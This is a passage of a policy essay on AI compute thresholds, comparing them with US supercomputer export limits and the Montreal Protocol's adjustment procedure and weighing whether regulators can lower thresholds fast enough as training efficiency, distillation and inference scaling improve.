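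Few sales were at stake, since exporters had applied for only 16 licences for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more in 2001, and the government had approved 15 of them. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs, so a foreign military that could buy them freely would have little reason to want anything faster.

All of these increases went ahead. Congress required presidents to give reasons but attached no consequence to poor ones. The auditors published their 2002 findings five months after the increase took effect.

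The presidents had one good argument, that buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. In December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. The State Department said in 2002 that Bush's report had shortcomings, but that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. GAO replied that clusters were harder to run, and cited a Defense Department analysis that found them inferior to a single fast machine. The old limits probably still slowed some buyers, but by then they could not have stopped a determined one.

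Like efficient AI training, clustering let people get a restricted capability without crossing the limit. Some experts suggested restricting the network equipment that links computers together, but critics answered that it was cheap and available from other countries. The presidents raised the limit instead. A regulator who finds dangerous AI models below a threshold could also decide to raise it.

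The power to change the limit also did little to fix a poor measure. By 2000, government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS no longer measured computer performance properly. The government kept using it until February 2006, when Bush replaced it with a new formula and set a new limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that Bush, too, had not fully answered the three questions in the Act.

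### Faster hardware and better algorithms

The computer limit rose mainly because hardware improved, so this history does not show that AI thresholds should rise. By 2001 a limit of 2,000 MTOPS would have covered ordinary desktop computers, which millions of people owned and nobody could have tracked. The closest equivalent in AI is cheaper hardware, which Heim and Koessler accept as a possible reason to raise a threshold.

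The argument for lowering an AI threshold is based on better algorithms, not better hardware. It would also have applied to computer exports, since a weapons designer with better software can do more with the same machine. But a lower export limit would have covered an even larger number of ordinary computers, and the presidents thought they could not enforce the existing limits.

### How the Montreal Protocol's limits change

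Under the Montreal Protocol's original terms, each state had to reduce its use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to 80 per cent of its 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The second cut would happen unless two-thirds of the states voting, together accounting for two-thirds of total consumption, voted to stop it, according to the 1987 text in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*. Miotti's draft AI treaty has a yearly review but no such default.

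The negotiators also included a way to go further. Under Article 2(9), the parties can change the limits for any chemical the treaty already covers:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs, at least every four years.
2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to agree by consensus.
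4. If they cannot, they may vote as a last resort. A change needs two-thirds of the states voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The change binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them, unless they choose another date.

No state has to ratify the change, and a state that voted against it must still comply or leave the treaty.

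For example, suppose 150 states vote: 110 developing countries and 40 richer ones. The change needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries and 21 from the richer states. One large producer can't block it, but 20 of the richer states can. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, by contrast, either the United States or China could veto a new limit alone.

The original 1987 voting rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more power to block a change. The 1990 London Amendment, as published by UNEP, replaced this condition with the two separate majorities. There is no well-known case of the parties having to vote on an adjustment, but the rule may still have affected negotiations, because a state that held out against consensus knew that the others could outvote it.

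### The record of tightening

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. In London in June 1990 they replaced the plan to halve CFC use by the late 1990s with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, about five years after the original plan, they brought the phase-out forward to 1996 for richer countries.

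The parties later tightened the limits on HCFCs. Companies had replaced many CFCs with these chemicals, which still damage the ozone layer, though less. The HCFC limit for richer countries included an allowance equal to 3.1 per cent of their past CFC use, which the parties cut to 2.8 per cent in December 1995, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. In 2007 they brought the HCFC phase-out forward by about ten years.

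These changes took longer than six months to come into force because the six-month period begins only when the UN sends its notice. The London adjustments took just over eight months, from 29 June 1990 to 7 March 1991. The parties agreed to the HCFC cut on 7 December 1995, and according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), it took effect on 5 August 1996. Including the six months' notice required before a meeting, a change on this timetable takes at least 14 months from proposal to effect.

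The power covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. The parties must amend the treaty to add a new one, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty with the same structure would let the parties lower a training cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP for everyone, but they would need an amendment to add a limit on the compute used to run models. The need for an amendment would matter if training compute became as poor a measure as MTOPS did.

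### What went with tightening and loosening

The easier procedure produced the looser limits. An American president could change a limit after writing a report and waiting, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol need consensus or a large majority. Making a limit easier to change therefore does not make it more likely to be lowered.

A limit that binds everyone at once seems to matter more. American companies argued that foreign rivals would take their sales if the limit stayed the same. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls by consensus, had a limit for the same machines. Its members raised it from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS in December 2000 to match American rules. When Bush raised the American limit to 190,000 without their agreement, the other members' limit was still 28,000, so American exporters had an advantage over companies in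 those countries. The need for consensus slowed the loosening but did not stop the United States from acting alone. A party to the Montreal Protocol can also act alone, but only by adopting stricter rules than the treaty's.

Both procedures called for an assessment before any change. Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels do the assessment and the parties base their decision on it. In the American case, the administration that wanted the increase also wrote the justification and took much of its market information from the companies that would benefit.

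Industry's interests also differed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and a faster phase-out then helped chemical companies that already had substitutes to sell. Computer makers had nothing comparable to gain from a stricter export limit.

Two cases show that such a procedure can lead to repeated tightening or repeated loosening, but they cannot establish a general pattern. They differ in too many ways to show how much the voting rule contributed, or whether the Montreal parties would have gone so far without substitutes.

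As with ozone, the case for a stricter AI threshold is about harm, but the commercial interests look more like those of the computer exporters. AI companies have no obvious product to sell in place of a more capable model, and in the EU the public pressure so far has been to raise the threshold.

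## Can lowering a threshold keep pace with efficiency gains?

A government that lowers its threshold every year can probably keep covering the same capabilities for several years, but it will have to regulate many more developers. It can't do this indefinitely, because some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. If efficiency keeps improving, dangerous training will also eventually fit on hardware that nobody monitors.

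### Capability that the training total misses

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that small models were overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score from a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

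This evidence is weaker than it looks because she compares parameters, not training compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23. The smaller model used more training compute, so we would expect it to perform better.

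Hooker's argument is stronger for improvements made after training. Developers can let a model search for information, take in whole books along with a question, or make many attempts and keep the best. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a gain of that size equals 1.5 to 2.7 years of progress.

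Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways to build a more capable model while staying below a threshold, and propose a legal fix for each:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | None given | Count it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute |
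| Distillation and other reuse of an older model | Up to about 10 times | Divide the threshold by ten, or apply the duties whenever the older model was above it |
| Adding untrained parameters to a finished model | 20 to 76 per cent | Lower the EU threshold to between 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 for these models |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times, or 1,000 to 10,000 times for maths and coding | Add the equivalent amount to the training total |

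The EU and California already count fine-tuning, so the other techniques matter more. The tenfold figure for distillation is uncertain, partly because Pistillo and Villalobos infer it from models that are smaller than their teachers. In one comparison they reproduce, distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, which is only a 2.5-fold saving. They also describe a developer who trains a large teacher model, never releases it, and sells a distilled copy that falls below the threshold. Applying the duties to the copy would cover that case if the regulator could find the teacher. It would work less well for a start-up that distils a rival's model, because it usually won't know how much compute the rival used.

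Computation per answer is the hardest to regulate. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that normally uses about 10^11 operations per request. If it uses a thousand times as many, it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and they would treat it as one. But a user can increase the computation per answer after the model is released, long after the developer needed to know which rules applied.

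They doubt that many developers would avoid a threshold this way, because every answer would become much more expensive. The expense may deter a company with millions of customers, but not somebody who wants a few dangerous answers. An A100 chip at full speed performs 10^14 operations in a third of a second, so even if each token needed that many operations, a 1,000-token answer would take only about five minutes.

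Lowering the threshold for everyone is a clumsy response to distillation and longer answers. If a developer could combine the full savings from both, which nobody seems to have shown, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP might match an ordinary one trained with 10^25. A general threshold of 10^22 would cover that model and a vast number of harmless ones. An adjustment that applied only to models built with these techniques would cover far fewer models.

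### Has the link between compute and capability weakened?

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives more weight to inference, the computation that developers and users spend on running finished models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a shift from scaling up training to scaling up inference. It uses a theory in which performance depends on the product of training and inference compute, so halving training compute and doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. On that theory, a hundredfold increase in inference would replace a hundredfold increase in training, which is more than Pistillo and Villalobos assume. The theory also implies diminishing returns to both, so a developer can't make up for a small model indefinitely by running it for longer.

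*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that teaching a model to use extra inference well can take very little training. It recommends including inference in any measure of a model's potential. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that training thresholds are still useful for screening models, but that governments also need ways to monitor and control inference.

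Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to critics that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat larger ones. A very large training run is therefore still good evidence that a model will be capable, but low training compute is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model is harmless.

### Using a threshold as a filter

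Defenders answer that a threshold is only a first filter and that the models it selects should then be tested. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have different functions and cannot replace one another. Heim and Koessler thought Hooker's essay lacked nuance about the role of compute thresholds as a first filter. They suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used.

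Using a compute threshold to trigger testing works well for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers can test them and then proceed, but it misses dangerous models below the threshold. Setting the threshold low reduces that risk but gives the regulator many more models to examine.

Capability tests can't simply replace compute thresholds as the filter, because they need a model to test and, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, they miss failures nobody has thought of. A compute threshold at least selects a model without anyone having to predict what might be wrong with it.

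The filter argument does little to support a cap, because a cap uses compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against. Barnett argues, however, that developers make many copies of a model while training it, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. If a model might be catastrophic, testing it after training may therefore be too late, and a crude limit beforehand could be the better choice.

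### What happens when training gets cheaper

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI in the United States, repeats a forecast by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre predicted that the cost of training a model with the capabilities expected at 10^26 FLOP would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and under $100,000 before 2030.

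The report also gives the trends behind such a fall. The compute needed for a given capability had been halving about every eight months, and the computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. Together these cut the cost fourfold a year:

cost = $150 million ÷ 4^t

where t is the number of years since August 2024. This gives about $1.3 million at the start of 2028 and $82,000 at the start of 2030, close to the forecast. For December 2026 it gives about $6 million.

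That figure is hard to check. Nobody was known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP when the forecast appeared, so there was no actual model whose capabilities a cheaper one could match. Estimates of the starting cost also vary. Heim and Koessler's $70 million would have fallen to under $3 million by now at the same rate. If efficiency has only doubled each year, the $150 million would have fallen to about $13 million.

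One reason to be cautious about the predicted savings is that the price of an H100 hardly fell between 2024 and 2025. *Certified Safe* put it at about $30,000 in 2024, and MIRI's 2025 figure of $500,000 for sixteen is about $31,000 each. The savings therefore depend on newer chips, cheaper rental or better methods.

Even the highest of these estimates is far below the $350 million that a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost at 2024 prices. A threshold lowered to keep covering the same capability would now apply to companies with a few million dollars to spend.

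### Who pays for each cut

Suppose the required safety tests cost $200,000. They would add 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $70 million training run of 10^26 FLOP, but 29 per cent to the cost of a $700,000 run of 10^24 FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls a threshold of 10^24 FLOP the most cautious of its options, but warns that it may create unnecessary burdens.

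Lowering a threshold also increases the regulator's work. In December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24, so a tenfold cut might have doubled the number of organisations to supervise. The increase could be larger, because many developers don't publish their compute and distillation is cheap enough for very small groups. Six people built Orca, which was distilled from OpenAI's models. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above any given threshold to grow faster each year even if the threshold isn't lowered.

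*Certified Safe* acknowledges that the regulator has reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, but argues that not raising it would be unreasonable because anyone with a few chips would then need a licence. That is a good argument against a licensing scheme like the paper's, which would require all these developers to get permission before training, but a much weaker one against asking them for a short report.

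The report also suggests tiers, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top. A regulator could then lower the reporting threshold every year but keep the licensing threshold fixed until companies' reports justified lowering it. The regulator could also use fees from large companies to subsidise small ones.

### Models already trained or in training

A lower threshold will also cover some models that have already been trained, and their developers may not know that these models are covered. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use. Requiring developers to record the compute used for any model at or above a tenth of the current threshold would solve this for cuts of up to tenfold, with little added burden.

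When a threshold is lowered, developers can still test and report on a finished model, but they can't get permission to train it retroactively. Training runs already in progress raise the same problem. Requiring the developer to stop would waste money it had spent lawfully, while exempting every run in progress would encourage companies to start large runs just before the change. A fairer rule would let the run finish and require the tests before release. This would be risky under a cap, which is meant to prevent the model from existing at all.

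Advance notice helps developers plan, but efficiency keeps improving during the notice period. If efficiency triples every year, it improves by a factor of 1.7 in six months. A regulator that considers 10^24 FLOP the right threshold today could therefore announce a threshold of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP that takes effect in six months. The regulator might be somewhat wrong about the rate, but the six-month gain would still be only 1.4 times if efficiency doubled every year and 2.4 times if it grew sixfold, so an error that size would be easy to correct at the next review.

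### When dangerous training fits on a gaming card

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that a training limit works only while advanced models need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and while models below the limit are not dangerous. Better algorithms can undermine both conditions. Governments can respond by lowering the limit, but this eventually stops working, for example if somebody can train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

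To see how far away that is, suppose a gaming card performs 10^14 useful operations a second, about a third of an A100's top speed. The time it needs is

training compute ÷ 10^14 seconds.

For 10^22 FLOP that is 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years. For 10^21 it is 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

Now suppose that dangerous training takes 10^24 FLOP today. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the table shows how soon the requirement would fall at each rate:

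| Compute needed for the dangerous model | Reached at threefold a year | Reached at sixtyfold a year | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Today | Today | 317 years |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.1 years | 7 months | 32 years |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4.2 years | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 10^21 FLOP | 6.3 years | 1.7 years | 116 days |

The last column assumes the speed of today's card. If card speed doubled every two years, a card bought 4.2 years from now would complete 10^22 FLOP in about nine months.

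Memory makes the task harder than these times suggest. A model with 9 billion parameters takes about 10^22 FLOP to train on 180 billion tokens. Common training methods need around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 144 gigabytes for this model, which is several times what a gaming card has. A developer would have to train a smaller model on more data, accept a much slower run or link several cards together. Barnett mentions limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters as one defence against training across many small sites.

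The amount of compute that dangerous training takes today matters even more than the speed of the card. If it takes 10^27 FLOP and that requirement falls threefold each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in 10.5 years. Nobody knows the true starting amount. Barnett thinks governments may not discover they have passed the point of no return until afterwards, and recommends acting early by tracking existing chips and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it.

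Better monitoring could let governments enforce a lower limit, but it will take time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to be in use. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 400 to 6,600 over those 5.5 to 8 years. Older chips without counters would still exist.

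The enforcement problem is much less serious for a reporting duty than for a cap. A company that sells a model has customers, employees and a reputation, and it can't easily hide the product. Regulators would miss criminals and secret projects, but a reporting law was never likely to catch them. A cap has to stop them, because one violation may be enough to defeat its purpose.

A trigger can still be useful after it stops covering every dangerous model, because governments can learn from tests on the first models which capabilities will later take less compute to reach. If the largest developers first reach a capability with 10^26 FLOP and efficiency improves threefold a year, it takes 6.3 years before someone can reach it with 10^23. Pistillo and colleagues hope that this interval will give people time to develop safety practices and defences before the capability spreads. At sixtyfold a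 year, the interval would be only 1.7 years.

### Alternatives to a lower number

Instead of setting a compute threshold, a law could apply to any company that spends more than, say, $100 million a year on developing AI. It would cover all of that company's models, including distilled and unreleased ones. A large developer could not avoid the law by using better algorithms, and a university laboratory would not have to worry that the next cut to a compute threshold would bring it under the law.

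Under a spending threshold, a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and remain outside the law. A fixed figure would also let more capable models through each year, like SB 1047's cost condition. These gaps matter a great deal if the aim is to control a particular capability, but hardly at all if it is to supervise the leading companies, which spend far more than $100 million anyway.

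*Certified Safe* also suggests lighter requirements based partly on a company's history. That would save the regulator work, but large, established companies already seem to get approval faster for other products. Newcomers might reasonably object to a rule that gave those companies another advantage.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to select a fixed percentage of each year's models, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. An efficient model could therefore qualify on performance despite its low compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on her essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds. If developers released 400 models in a year, a rule for the top 5 per cent would cover 20. If they released another 3,600 small models, the same rule would cover 200. No company could know before the end of the year whether its model was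 in the top 5 per cent. The rule would also stop covering models with a given dangerous capability once enough better models existed.

Designating individual models by capability, as the European Commission can, avoids these problems but takes effect only after somebody has found the model. That delay may be tolerable when a company sells access to a model on its own servers, but not when it has published the weights.

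Of the alternatives discussed here, only limits on research, like those in MIRI's draft agreement, would slow the efficiency gains themselves. Barnett believes governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. But he acknowledges that researchers could evade them by moving to countries that refuse inspections, and that restrictions on people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research. Governments would therefore have to adopt the limits before then, when the need for them would be harder to prove.
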